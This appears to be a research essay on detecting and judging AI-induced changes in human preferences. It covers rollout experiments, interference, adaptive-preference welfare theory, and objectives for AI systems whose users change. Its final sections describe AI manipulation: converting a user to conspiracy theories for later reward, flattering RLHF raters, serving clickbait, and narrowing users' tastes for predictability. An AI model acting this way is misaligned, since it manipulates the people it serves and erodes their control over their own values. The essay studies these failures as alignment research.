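On the World Values Survey, the six models scored between 1.20 and 1.28. A crude method that drew each answer separately from the real distribution for that question, ignoring any link between a person's answers, scored 1.16. A statistical model that also captured how pairs of answers are related scored 1.04. These two methods had the advantage of using the real answers. Some stronger models and settings did about as well as the crude method or better, but none did as well as the statistical model.

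This weakness matters for scenario questions because the developer needs to know which answers come from the same person. If half of parents would buy a subscription and half would ban it, those could be the same parents or entirely different ones. A simulation could get both percentages right and still miss that the same parents want to buy the subscription and ban it.

Simulated people also tend to be too similar, which *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) calls variance collapse. In the subscription example, suppose a simulation reproduced the average value at every level of peer use, but its answers varied around that average by only $7 instead of $18. At a price of $23, the share of buyers would settle at about 17 or 79 percent, depending on where it started. The developer would prepare for a tipping point that the real parents' answers do not imply.

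The amounts can also be wrong. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) cites a study of laptops in which the values GPT-3.5, now an old model, gave for memory and storage were 64 to 90 percent of what people would pay. Better information about each person helps. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* mentions a project that was 85 percent as accurate as people are at repeating their own answers, but it first interviewed each person for two hours.

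None of these tests covers conditions that do not yet exist. Researchers usually validate a simulation by comparing it with human data, and *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) lists typical checks, such as whether demand falls as the price rises and whether the amounts match those from human studies. No human data exist for a society in which 80 percent of people use an unreleased system. The language model learned from text written under the old conditions, so it has much the same gap as the preference model it is supposed to correct. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* cites the view that settings with little coverage in the training data are the most fundamental barrier to such simulations. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) warns more generally of a gap between "survey-shaped output and valid evidence".

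Simulated respondents can still help a developer prepare the questions by revealing an ambiguous scenario or a condition the developer forgot. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* advises trusting the numerical results only when there is human evidence about the specific quantity of interest, and otherwise correcting them or abandoning the method. A developer could gather some of that evidence by asking real people about two or three of the levels and comparing their answers with the simulated ones. Published experiments such as the one with the parents are less suitable, because their results may be in a recent language model's training data.

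## Testing for changed preferences during a rollout

During a gradual rollout, some people have the AI system before others, so a developer can compare what the two groups choose instead of asking people to imagine the new conditions. Comparing answers from before and after release is not enough to show that the AI changed preferences, because people contradict themselves, tastes change for reasons unrelated to AI, and a widely used system can affect people who never use it. How often people contradict themselves is worth measuring first, because it determines how many people the later tests need.

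### How often people contradict themselves

For *Moral Change or Noise?* (2026), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Participants judged 60 pairs per session, in up to five sessions about 45 hours apart. The same six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the order of patients and features shuffled to keep participants from recognising them. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

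Participants departed from their own most common answer between 6 and 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair, even though no AI system came into use between the sessions. They did so more often when they found the choice hard and when they weighed many features at once. Keswani and colleagues therefore argue that the reversals are not just random noise, though for a developer they are still change that happens without AI.

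The effect on a before-and-after survey is larger than those percentages suggest. If everyone departed from their usual answer 20 percent of the time, a person's answers to the same question before and after release would differ 32 percent of the time ($2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2$). A developer could see about a third of users change their answers even though nobody's preferences had changed.

Reversals in opposite directions tend to cancel out in the overall shares, but only while people remain equally careful. Suppose 75 percent of raters prefer a tailored letter, but 6 percent of answers are the reverse of what the rater prefers. Then 72 percent of answers favor the tailored letter. If the raters get tired and 20 percent of answers are reversed, the share drops to 65 percent even though their preferences haven't changed. A preference model fitted to the later answers would learn a score gap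 of 0.62 between the two letters instead of 0.94.

An easy safeguard is to ask some questions twice in the same session and again months later. If answers given minutes apart differ as often as answers given months apart, the longer gap probably made no difference. If the later answers differ more, something has changed, though the AI may not be the cause.

Keswani and colleagues also trained models to predict each person's choices. They grouped participants by how consistently each person answered the repeated questions and how closely models fitted to that person's separate sessions agreed. The error rate of a neural network based on the Bradley–Terry formula was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. For the unstable group, the error rate also rose as the model predicted further ahead, clearly so for three of the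 four sessions used for training. The extended version of *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) shows a small rise even for the most stable group. A model's accuracy can therefore decline within two weeks of training even when no AI is in use, so an increase in errors after a release may have another cause.

It is harder to say which answers the model should match. Some participants relied increasingly on the one feature they cared about most. They may have been tired, or working out what they really thought, in which case their later answers are the better guide. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell which from choices alone and should also collect people's reasons.

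The study used hypothetical cases and laypeople, so a developer would have to measure the reversal rate again for other tasks. It was also too short to show how preferences drift over a year. To measure that drift, the developer should also ask people in places the system has not reached the same questions on the same dates.

### Randomising the system's outputs

Suppose an email assistant gives formal drafts to workers it predicts will like them and casual drafts to the rest. A month later, the workers who received formal drafts prefer formality more than the others do. This doesn't show whether the drafts changed their preferences, because the assistant chose the drafts based on what people already liked.

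*Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) solves this by choosing predictions at random. The developer tosses a coin for each person, acts on the result, records what the person later does and compares the two groups. Because the groups were assigned at random, a large difference between them must come from what the system did. The developer can run the test while collecting training data, before the model is finished. In the office example, half the workers would get formal drafts for a month and half would get casual ones. Everyone would then choose between the same pair of drafts.

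Let $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$ be the shares choosing the formal draft in the two groups, let $s$ be their sum, and let $N$ be the number of people in each group. Gower-Winter and Krempl compare the groups with a chi-squared test, which measures how far the results are from what one would expect if the groups did not differ. If both groups came out exactly at their expected shares, the test statistic would be

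$$\chi^2 = \frac{2N(\alpha_0-\alpha_1)^2}{s(2-s)}$$

By the usual 5 percent standard, the test detects a difference when this number exceeds 3.841. Setting it equal to 3.841 and solving for $N$ gives their formula for the sample size:

$$N = 3.841 \times \frac{s(2-s)}{2(\alpha_0-\alpha_1)^2}$$

The developer needs about 767 people per group to detect a shift from 50 to 55 percent. Detecting a shift from 50 to 52 percent takes about 4,800 per group, because the required number grows with the inverse square of the difference.

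Gower-Winter and Krempl describe $N$ as the minimum needed. The formula places the expected result exactly on the threshold, so a trial of this size would miss a real five-point shift about half the time, when chance puts the actual result below the threshold. To detect a shift 80 percent of the time, the developer has to replace 3.841 with about 7.85, which roughly doubles the group sizes, to 1,570 people for the larger shift and 9,800 for the smaller one.

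Inconsistent answers increase the required sample size further. If 20 percent of answers are the opposite of what people actually prefer, true shares of 50 and 55 percent are measured as 50 and 53 percent. The formula then gives about 2,130 people per group instead of 767, or about 4,360 for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

In simulations, Gower-Winter and Krempl found that ten people per group were enough to distinguish two shares that were very far apart, while even 10,000 could not reliably distinguish shares that were nearly equal. They call the cases that a given number of people cannot resolve "regions of indistinguishability". They also added artificial effects to six public data sets, including medical records and loan applications, and tested a tenth of each. Detection was harder when one outcome was much more common than the other. In the breast cancer data, for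 example, most tumours were benign, and the groups soon looked the same when the added effects pushed both further towards benign. Detection was easier in simulations where only wrong predictions affected the outcome.

Gower-Winter and Krempl's one test on real behaviour used records from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion site that had placed some recommended items at random. They treated an item's position, left or right, as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position made a detectable difference in the men's data (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87). The men's effect was so small that the test detected it in only 52 percent of random samples of 100,000 recommendations, partly because very few recommendations led to a click. They then use the women's data as an example of a setting with no effect, but the test does not justify this, because it could easily have missed an effect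 as small as the men's.

The test can also miss effects that cancel out. Suppose a month of casual drafts raises the share of junior staff who prefer casual emails by ten points and lowers it by ten points among senior staff. If the two groups are the same size, the overall share does not change. Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge that their method can show that predictions affect outcomes but cannot rule it out when people respond differently. Testing junior and senior staff separately would solve the problem, provided the developer thinks to divide them that way and can recruit a full sample of each. The method also requires the developer to give some people an output that probably suits them less, which is a minor problem with emails but a serious one with medical treatment.

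### Swapping outputs over time

If a system is already in use, the developer can rely less on randomisation and more on alternating what each group receives. In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) divide incoming cases into groups, give each group a fixed prediction and swap the predictions at regular intervals. They check whether cases of a given kind become more common in whichever group is currently getting the matching prediction. In the office example, the sales team would get formal drafts and the engineers casual ones, and the teams would swap the next month. If the taste for formality rises in whichever team has the formal drafts, a general trend towards casual writing cannot explain the rise.

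In simulations by Gower-Winter and colleagues, longer intervals made real effects easier to find, unless background changes came faster than the swaps. The method also raised false alarms in up to 20 percent of runs where no effect existed. They consider this rate low, but they had set the test's threshold at 1 percent. A developer should treat a single alarm as a reason to repeat the test.

The swapping should begin early in a rollout, because an ordinary model that handled part of the cases could quickly bring the data to a performatively stable state, after which there was no further change to detect. All of these experiments used artificial effects, because Gower-Winter and colleagues knew of no real data set in which anyone had shown that predictions changed later data.

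### Why a trial on individuals misses a changed equilibrium

Both methods are vulnerable to what statisticians call interference, the situation in which one person's treatment affects another person's outcome.

Suppose the chance that a worker prefers a chatbot's thank-you note to a handwritten one is

$$P = 0.3 + 0.1\,T + 0.4\,S$$

where $T$ is 1 if the worker uses the AI and 0 if not, and $S$ is the share of colleagues who use it. In a trial with a few dozen people at a large company, $S$ is close to zero. About 40 percent of users prefer the chatbot's note, against 30 percent of the others, so the developer measures a gain of 0.1. Once everyone has the AI, the share is $0.3 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.8$, a rise of 0.5.

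A bigger trial of the same kind would not help. If half the staff used the AI, 60 percent of users and 50 percent of non-users would prefer the chatbot's note, so the difference would still be 0.1. The developer would measure that difference more precisely but still miss most of the change.

*Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects Using Exposure Contrasts* (2024) gives the usual names for these quantities. A direct effect is the difference between users and non-users when the share of other people who are users stays the same. Here it is 0.1. An indirect effect is the effect of changing that share on people whose own use stays the same. Here it is 0.4 when the share rises from 0% to 100%. The total effect is the sum, 0.5.

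To measure the indirect effect, the developer has to randomise twice. Each community, such as an office or a town, first gets a random level of adoption. The developer then chooses at random which people in it receive the AI. With the formula above, large offices would show these shares preferring the chatbot's note:

| Share of the office using the AI | Users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 30% |
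| 25% | 50% | 40% |
| 50% | 60% | 50% |
| 75% | 70% | 60% |
| 100% | 80% | – |

Comparing the cells in any row gives the direct effect, and comparing those in the non-user column shows how the AI affects people who do not use it. A trial within one office cannot measure this second effect.

### Community trials in Bangladesh and France

One of the clearest examples is a sanitation experiment that Guiteras, Levinsohn and Mobarak ran in 380 rural communities in Bangladesh, home to 18,254 households (*Encouraging sanitation investment in the developing world*, 2015). Some communities received only a hygiene campaign. In others, the poorer three-quarters of households could also enter a public lottery for a voucher that took 75 percent off the price of latrine parts. The economists randomly set the share of winners in each of these communities at about 25, 50 or 75 percent.

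The table shows how much more likely households were to own a hygienic latrine than similar households in communities that had only the campaign, in percentage points:

| Share of eligible households winning vouchers | Winners | Losers |
|---|---|---|
| About 25% | 13.7 | 0.9 |
| About 50% | 20.9 | 2.7 |
| About 75% | 20.4 | 6.9 |

All winners got the same discount, but they were about seven percentage points more likely to own a latrine when half of their eligible neighbours had won than when a quarter had. Among losers, only the 6.9 figure is too large to put down to chance, but it is still striking because these households had to pay full price.

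Suppose a planner had seen only the communities with 25 percent winners. Ownership there was 12.8 points higher among winners than losers, so the planner would have expected vouchers for 75 percent of households to raise ownership by $0.75 \times 12.8$, or 9.6 points. The table implies an average rise of about 17 points ($0.75 \times 20.4 + 0.25 \times 6.9$). A planner who tried only the two higher levels would have wrongly concluded that winners did not respond to their neighbours.

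In *Demand Estimation with Strategic Complementarities*, Mobarak, Levinsohn and Guiteras (2019) explain why good randomisation between households is no protection. In their model, a household's decision depends on the price and on $s$, the share of neighbours who adopt. The response of $s$ to a proportional change in price is

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial P / P} = \frac{\alpha\, s(1-s)}{1-\gamma\, s(1-s)}$$

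where $\alpha$ is the household's own sensitivity to price and $\gamma$ its sensitivity to neighbours. Randomising prices between households reveals only the top of the fraction. If half the households own a latrine and $\gamma$ is 2, to take an invented value, the bottom is 0.5 and the full response is twice what the trial suggests. As $\gamma s(1-s)$ approaches 1, a small discount can set off a very large change, much as a small change in thresholds did in Granovetter's crowds.

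Further experiments suggested why neighbours influenced each other. Other people were more likely to adopt latrines when subsidies went to socially marginal households than when they went to community leaders. Mobarak and colleagues take this as a sign of shame, since going without a latrine becomes embarrassing once the lowest-status neighbours have one. If they are right, the vouchers had started to change a social norm.

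Interference can also make a trial overstate a programme's benefit. In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) studied job-search help for unemployed young graduates in 235 French labour markets. In each market, they randomly offered the help to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of eligible people. After eight months, people offered help were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than those in the same markets who were not. But those not offered help were 2.1 points less likely to have one than similar people in markets without the programme. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that nearly all of the apparent gain came from worse outcomes for the comparison group.

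The 2.1-point loss is statistically weak, and Crépon and colleagues could not show that it grew with the share of people helped. They did find stronger displacement where jobs were scarce, as expected if people were competing for a fixed number of openings. An AI letter-writer might produce the same pattern. Applicants with it would get more interviews than those without it, and a developer could mistake this for an improvement in hiring.

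### When there are only a few communities

A company may have thousands of users but only a few offices willing to take part. Standard statistical methods can be unreliable with so few offices, because people in the same office are not independent. *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* (Liu, Shaikh and Zhong, 2026) offers an alternative based on shuffling.

To compare offices at 20 and 60 percent adoption, the developer averages the answers of workers who did not receive the AI at each level and calculates the difference. The developer then recalculates the difference for every possible way of shuffling the labels "20 percent" and "60 percent" among the offices. If other people's use has no effect, the difference under the real labels should be typical of the differences under the shuffled ones. The comparison excludes users because, even assuming no spillover, the developer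 cannot know how a non-user would have answered with the AI.

This test needs several offices at each level. With two at each level, there are only six ways to assign them, so even the most extreme result would occur by chance one time in six. Adding thousands of workers to those four offices would not lower that probability. With four offices at each level, there are 70 ways to assign them, and the probability of the most extreme result falls to 1.4 percent. Liu and colleagues found no significant spillovers when they applied their tests to a cash-transfer experiment in Malawi, which had few areas at each level.

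The method assumes that communities do not affect each other and that only the number of users matters, not who they are. The latrine experiments cast doubt on the second assumption, since marginal households influenced their neighbours more than leaders did. A developer should at least record whether the early users in each office were senior or junior.

The first assumption is a bigger problem for AI. Offices exchange emails, and workers read about chatbots in the same news. If habits spread from an office with the AI to one without it, the two will look more alike than they otherwise would, and the developer will underestimate the change. On a platform like Freelancer.com, employers everywhere see the same applicants, so towns are not separate communities. The developer might randomise by type of job instead, for example by giving translators the letter-writer before web designers get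 it, though some people apply for both types of job.

Even a trial with well-separated communities covers only changes that can happen within a community. Guiteras and colleagues agreed latrine prices with local masons in advance, so their experiment could not show how a national programme would affect prices. Similarly, an office trial could not show what happens when a whole profession stops writing its own letters.

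### Refitting the model as adoption grows

During the rollout, the developer can also refit the preference model at each stage and check whether its weights stay the same. This tests for super exogeneity, a property that the econometricians Robert Engle, David Hendry and Jean-François Richard defined in *Exogeneity* (1983). Roughly, a model that explains choices by certain conditions has this property if one can estimate its weights without also modelling how the conditions arise, and if the weights stay the same when the process behind those conditions changes. The weights of the models that Lucas criticised did not stay the same, because people's responses changed along with the policy.

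For example, let the score gap between two applicants depend on how much more tailored one letter is and how much lower one bid is:

$$\text{gap} = b_1 \times \text{tailoring} + b_2 \times \text{saving}$$

If AI makes most letters equally tailored, but employers still respond to a given difference in tailoring as they did before, $b_1$ stays the same and the model needs no correction. If employers stop trusting tailored letters, $b_1$ falls.

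To judge whether a weight has changed, the developer compares the difference with its statistical uncertainty. Suppose 750 of 1,000 employers preferred a tailored letter to a generic one before release, and 700 of another 1,000 do afterwards. The fitted gaps are 1.10 and 0.85. For $n$ choices with a share $p$ on one side, the standard error of a gap is about $1/\sqrt{np(1-p)}$, so

$$z = \frac{1.10 - 0.85}{\sqrt{0.073^2 + 0.069^2}} \approx 2.5$$

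A value beyond 1.96 would occur by chance less than 5 percent of the time, so this change is probably real. The calculation does not show what caused it.

The pattern across several weights gives a clue. In a logistic model, careless answers shrink all the weights by about the same proportion, because they pull every choice towards an even split. A change in what tailoring tells employers should mainly affect one weight. With invented numbers:

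| | Before release | Answers become less careful | Tailoring becomes less informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on tailoring | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Weight on a bid $10 lower | 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.4 |
| Dollar value of tailoring | $25 | $25 | $10 |

The dollar value of tailoring is the weight on tailoring divided by the weight on price, so it doesn't change when raters simply answer less carefully, which shrinks both weights in proportion. The weight on tailoring alone falls both when raters value tailoring less and when they answer less carefully. A developer who tracked only that weight might retrain the model when the raters just needed shorter sessions.

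Weights can also change without the AI. In the kidney study, models fitted to the same person's answers tended to agree less when the sessions were further apart, although the correlation was weak (−0.12). The developer should therefore also refit the model in places without the AI, and check whether the weights changed more in places with it.

If communities differ in adoption, the developer can test the model harder by fitting it to data from some adoption levels and predicting preferences at another. In the thank-you note example, 50 percent of users prefer the chatbot's note in offices with 25 percent adoption, and 60 percent do in offices with 50 percent adoption. For an office with 75 percent adoption, a model that ignores colleagues' use would average these and predict 55 percent, while one that includes it would predict 70 percent, which is correct. Passing this test is better evidence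 than a good fit to the latest data, though a norm could still collapse above 75 percent adoption.

Constant weights are reassuring only if conditions have changed. Refitting a model after a month in which adoption rose from 1 to 2 percent is not much of a test. The weights could also be constant because the assistant keeps drawing users back to their earlier preferences.

Monitoring the model's errors cannot replace these checks. Gower-Winter and colleagues tested DDM, a common drift detector that raises an alarm when a model's error rate goes up. It did not detect the model's influence in any scenario they tried, because the feedback did not raise the error rate and sometimes lowered it. They also used a detector called ADWIN to monitor the incoming data. It detected most of the changes that a simple model caused, but could not distinguish them from changes with other causes.

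### Matching results to causes

A change in preferences will often have several causes. If the share of people who prefer casual emails rises by eight percentage points in offices with the assistant and by five in offices without it, background drift probably accounts for five of the eight. The developer can check whether the remaining three points appear among users, non-users or both, using samples large enough to detect a difference that small. If no comparison shows a change, the preferences may have held, the samples may have been too small, or effects in opposite directions may have cancelled out.

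The table gives the result to expect if only one cause is present. "Noise" here includes tired or careless answers.

| Comparison | Noise | Background drift | Individual influence | Changed equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers minutes apart and months apart | Disagree about equally often | Disagree more after months | Disagree more after months, among users | Disagree more after months, among users and non-users |
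| Places without the AI, before and after release | Same preferences once answers are equally careful | Preferences change | No change | No change, if the places are well separated |
| People in one place who randomly received different outputs | No difference | No difference | Different preferences | Little or no difference |
| Non-users where few people and where many people have the AI | No difference | No difference | No difference | Different preferences |
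| Weights in the refitted model | Shrink or grow together | Change everywhere | Change among users | Change for everyone where adoption is high |

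## Choosing what to do when the preferences no longer hold

If a rollout trial shows that an AI system changed what people choose, the developer has to decide whether to update the preference model to match. More data of the same kind cannot settle this, because people's answers now depend on conditions the system helped create.

One way to start is to compare two whole arrangements. Let A be life before the system's release and B be life with the system in wide use. The developer asks people who are used to A which of the two they would rather live in, then asks people who are used to B:

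| | People used to A prefer A | People used to A prefer B |
|---|---|---|
| **People used to B prefer A** | A wins under both | Each loses under its own |
| **People used to B prefer B** | Each wins under its own | B wins under both |

If B wins under both, the developer has good reason to continue the rollout and update the model. If A wins under both, the developer should look for a way to return to A, even if people in B use the system every day.

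If people prefer whichever arrangement they live under, that is a reason to leave them where they are, but it doesn't show that either arrangement is better. A company therefore can't treat its users' satisfaction as proof of progress, nor can its critics treat the earlier objections as proof of harm. If people instead prefer whichever arrangement they don't have, they regret the change and would regret undoing it too. The developer then needs a third arrangement, or at least an easy way for people to switch.

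The question has to be about whole arrangements because choices made within them can mislead. In the thank-you note example, a worker whose colleagues all use chatbots also uses one, because there it scores 4 and handwriting scores 1. The same worker would still prefer an office where everyone writes by hand, which scores 5. That office, arrangement A, wins under both sets of preferences, although choices alone would suggest that each arrangement wins under its own.

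It also helps to ask the same people twice. Support for Stockholm's congestion charge was 34 percent shortly before the trial and 68 percent five years after it. If nobody moved from support to opposition, 34 percent favoured the charge both times, 32 percent opposed it both times and 34 percent changed sides. A third of the city would then have reversed the majority. A developer in a similar position should find out what the people who stayed opposed had lost. Some people used to A will also misjudge what B would be like, so the question should describe B as accurately as possible.

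### Improvements that cannot circle back

The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker has worked since the 1970s on how to compare arrangements when each comes out best under the preferences it produces. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013), he likens judging an economy by preferences that it shapes to measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table. He argues that the rod could still be useful to someone who knew how its length changed.

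He hypothesises that preferences are adaptive, meaning that they shift in favour of whatever people currently have. If someone used to $x$ prefers $y$, they will still prefer $y$ after getting used to it. For example, a Berliner who would rather live in Paris will still prefer Paris after moving there. Ties aside, this is the same as assuming that people never prefer $y$ when used to $x$ and $x$ when used to $y$.

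Now suppose that someone moves from A to B to C and approves each step by the preferences held at the time. Von Weizsäcker proves that, under certain conditions, such a sequence never returns to its starting point. The proof is short if the values people attach to things can be compared before and after their preferences change. Write $u(y;x)$ for the value of $y$ to someone used to $x$, and assume that an arrangement is never worth more to people used to something else than to people used to it. Then

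$$u(A;A) < u(B;A) \le u(B;B) < u(C;B) \le u(C;C)$$

Each $<$ marks a step the person approves, and each $\le$ marks the person getting used to the result. The value keeps rising, so C cannot be the same as A. Von Weizsäcker's general proof does not require comparable values.

The theorem offers a way to break the tie between A and B. People may reject a jump from A to B but accept a series of small steps that ends there, because their preferences change along the way. If no series of approved steps leads back, B is in a certain sense superior. This conclusion assumes that people prefer a path of approved improvements to staying where they are, even though they know the path will change their preferences. Von Weizsäcker calls this assumption the improvement axiom.

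The conditions are demanding. The theorem concerns bundles of goods whose quantities can vary smoothly. Preferences must be continuous, and people must always prefer a bundle with more of everything. If an indifference curve from someone's old preferences and one from the new preferences pass through the same bundle, they must either coincide or meet only there. (With more than two goods, there is a further condition.) Without such conditions, adaptive preferences can go in circles, as von Weizsäcker shows with an example of three options. With thank-you notes in place of his abstract bundles, the rankings are:

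| What the office is used to | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten notes | Chatbot notes | Handwritten notes | No notes |
| Chatbot notes | No notes | Chatbot notes | Handwritten notes |
| No notes | Handwritten notes | No notes | Chatbot notes |

Every pair of options fits the definition of adaptive preferences, yet the office would approve moving from handwriting to chatbots, then to no notes, then back to handwriting. Developers often release AI systems in a few distinct versions, so they cannot assume that the theorem applies.

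Preferences may also fail to adapt. *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (von Weizsäcker, 2005) describes "anti-adaptive" preferences, where people come to value what they have less than they used to. Someone who likes change for its own sake could be led through a series of apparent improvements back to where they started. According to *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability* (von Weizsäcker, 2014), such circles are impossible if and only if preferences are adaptive. The gap between willingness to accept and willingness to pay fits von Weizsäcker's hypothesis that preferences are adaptive, but the appeal of a new AI product might still wear off.

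A bigger gap here is that, in the 2013 theorem, people's preferences can depend only on their own past consumption. Von Weizsäcker thinks imitation works in a similar way, but he calls its welfare economics more complex, and his later book has a whole part on influences between people. Many effects of AI come from other people's use of it. Each family could approve buying an AI subscription, and then all of them could approve a ban that takes them back to the start. Many of the parents surveyed about Claude Pro apparently would approve both. This circle can occur without anyone's preferences changing, so a theorem about how preferences adapt cannot rule it out.

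Even where the theorem holds, it is doubtful that an approved path justifies its destination. In *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, the economist Christoph Vanberg finds the improvement axiom plausible for someone learning the piano but much less so for someone taking up drinking or smoking. He also warns that a planner who thought B truly better could use the theorem to justify forcing people to jump to B.

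Von Weizsäcker has a partial answer to the smoking example. Smokers may be stuck at a local optimum, where every small change looks worse although a larger change would be better. He suggests that advertising may be illegitimate if it keeps people there when they would otherwise have left. The same test would count against an assistant that caused value lock-in. He is less concerned about entrepreneurs, such as Steve Jobs, who launch products that most people would have rejected beforehand, and he takes later sales as a sign of improvement. But the TikTok experiments suggest that sales are weak evidence of improvement.

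### Eight objectives for an AI whose users change

Another difficulty is that, for an AI system that plans ahead, the easiest way to satisfy people may be to change them. Micah Carroll and four colleagues at Berkeley began to formalize this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*.

In the usual model of such a system, a Markov decision process, each action changes the state of the world and earns a reward by a fixed rule. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person evaluates things. In simplified notation, let $w$ be the state of the world, $h$ the person's cognitive state and $a$ the AI's action. The next step follows

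$$(w_{t+1}, h_{t+1}) \sim P(\cdot \mid w_t, h_t, a_t)$$

and the reward for an action is $R_h(w,a)$, so the same action can be good by one cognitive state and bad by another. If no policy is best by every cognitive state the person could reach, Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous.

In their main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. Bob doesn't want to see them and scores the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores every later exposure at +100. Whether or not the AI shows him the theories, he ends up with preferences that favor what it did. If doing nothing counts as zero, the total is zero after two exposures and 800 after ten.

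Another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a man named Derek who longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it, so each arrangement loses under its own. A third concerns clickbait, which people click on now but which makes them trust the recommendations less later. Carroll and colleagues use such examples to compare eight objectives that an AI could pursue:

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | How it can go wrong |
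|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Converts Bob, because his later approval outweighs the early cost |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Converts Bob and ignores the early cost |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Keeps Bob a conspiracy theorist if he begins as one, and makes Derek a poet |
| Natural shifts reward | That of the person they would have become without the AI | Makes Derek a poet, and gives up on helping people develop further |
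| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the AI may not alter how the person develops | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, with no regard for later | Serves clickbait, and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged reward | That of one chosen cognitive state | Someone has to choose it, and the AI may still lead the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every reachable cognitive state must rate the AI at least as good as its absence | Often permits only inaction |

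If several policies pass, ParetoUD also requires the AI to follow one that no other passing policy beats. One policy beats another if it is at least as good according to the preferences in every cognitive state and better according to those in some. With only two arrangements, A and B, ParetoUD would allow a move from A to B only if B did at least as well as A under both sets of preferences.

Carroll and colleagues liken standard RLHF for chatbots to the final-reward objective, because raters judge an answer after reading it and the AI can gain by flattering them. Keeping an old preference model in use resembles the initial-reward objective. Changing how far ahead the AI plans does not remove the problem either, because a short horizon favours clickbait and a long one gives the AI time to benefit from converting Bob.

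The examples are invented, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues also observe that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable. For instance, Bob could be afraid of water and the AI could be his swimming coach. No formula that uses only these numbers could distinguish the coaching from the conspiracy theories.

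ParetoUD avoids that judgement by comparing the AI with its absence, though Carroll and colleagues admit that this absence can be hard to define. Defining it would be particularly hard after a release, when switching the system off would itself disrupt the lives of people used to B.

Later work has done more to extend the model than to settle which objective to choose. Tomašev and colleagues' population model, for example, comes close to using a privileged reward, because in that model the present environment determines which values serve people best.

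### Ways to judge a change in preferences

Carroll and colleagues say that the right objective depends on what counts as welfare for people who change, and they cite the philosopher Richard Pettigrew on that question. He proposes giving weight to a person's past, present and future selves and choosing whatever has the highest weighted average. With just two selves and a weight $k$ on the earlier one,

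$$\text{value}(x) = k\,u_{\text{before}}(x) + (1-k)\,u_{\text{after}}(x)$$

Suppose the earlier self values A at 10 and B at 6, while the later self values A at 3 and B at 8. A weighted average of these values favors A if the earlier self gets more than about 56 percent of the weight. The initial-reward and final-reward objectives are the extreme cases, with all the weight on one self. Averaging makes the compromise explicit, but it requires comparable values for the two selves, and it does not remove the incentive to influence people. For example, with 60 percent of the weight on the earlier self, A wins by 7.2 to 6.8, but if an AI could make the later self value B at 12, B would win by 8.4 to 7.2.

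Nora Ammann judges a change in values by how it came about instead of by how the person's earlier and later selves rate the result. In her post *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, she calls a change illegitimate if something seriously impaired the person's ability to direct or correct it. In one of her examples, an AI assistant gets better at predicting someone's meals by narrowing their tastes to burgers and fries. No one intended any harm, but the person lost a richer set of preferences without taking part in the decision.

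Ammann explains the risk with performative prediction, arguing that firms profit from making people easier to predict. A commenter who had worked on recommender systems found this misleading. Most recommenders, the commenter said, choose whatever someone will click on next, which can make the person less predictable later, and any loss of variety is accidental. The commenter worried more about systems that plan over many steps and learn that changing people helps them meet their objectives. Even a well-meaning firm could build one, because it would not know how to specify which changes are legitimate. Ammann largely agreed, but replied that the pressure towards predictability comes from prediction combined with commercial incentives, and that a whole economy run with advanced AI might steer people even if no single system planned to.

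The objection seems right about planning systems, but it concerns the cause of a change and doesn't undermine the test of legitimacy. That test has a different weakness when a custom changes. Any worker in the office could have kept writing thank-you notes by hand, so nobody lost control over their own behaviour, but no worker could have preserved the custom alone. For changes like this, the test would have to be whether people could correct the course together.

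The most direct reply to Carroll and colleagues is by Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran, who treat alignment as control over how preferences develop. In *Constructive Alignment*, they criticise ParetoUD because inaction always passes it, a weakness that Carroll and colleagues had also pointed out. They would let an AI influence people within five limits:

- It should not cause too much conflict between a person's layers of preference, which run from momentary wants to lasting values.
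- The person should still endorse the path when looking back on it.
- The AI's total influence should stay within a budget.
- Factual errors that affect preferences should not grow.
- When the AI is unsure what someone wants, it should keep that person's options open.

One limit can catch cases that another misses. For example, Bob the conspiracy theorist would endorse his own conversion, but the limit on factual errors would presumably prevent it.

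The budget compares people's expected preferences under the AI's policy $\pi$ with those under a baseline policy $\pi_0$:

$$\sum_t d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[h_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[h_t]\big) \le B$$

where $d$ is a measure of distance and $B$ here is the size of the budget. This would catch an assistant that holds preferences in place. If the share of staff who prefer formal emails would have dropped from 60 to 40 percent without the assistant but stays at 60 with it, the distance is 20 points, although nothing has visibly changed.

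The cap that Kanwal and Tran add needs more work. It is meant to limit the speed of change, but their formula limits the size of the gap at each moment. With a cap of 5 points, a sudden shift of 4 points would pass, while a drift of one point a year would exceed it in the sixth year. Because the formula compares averages, an office-wide version would also miss opposite effects on junior and senior staff.

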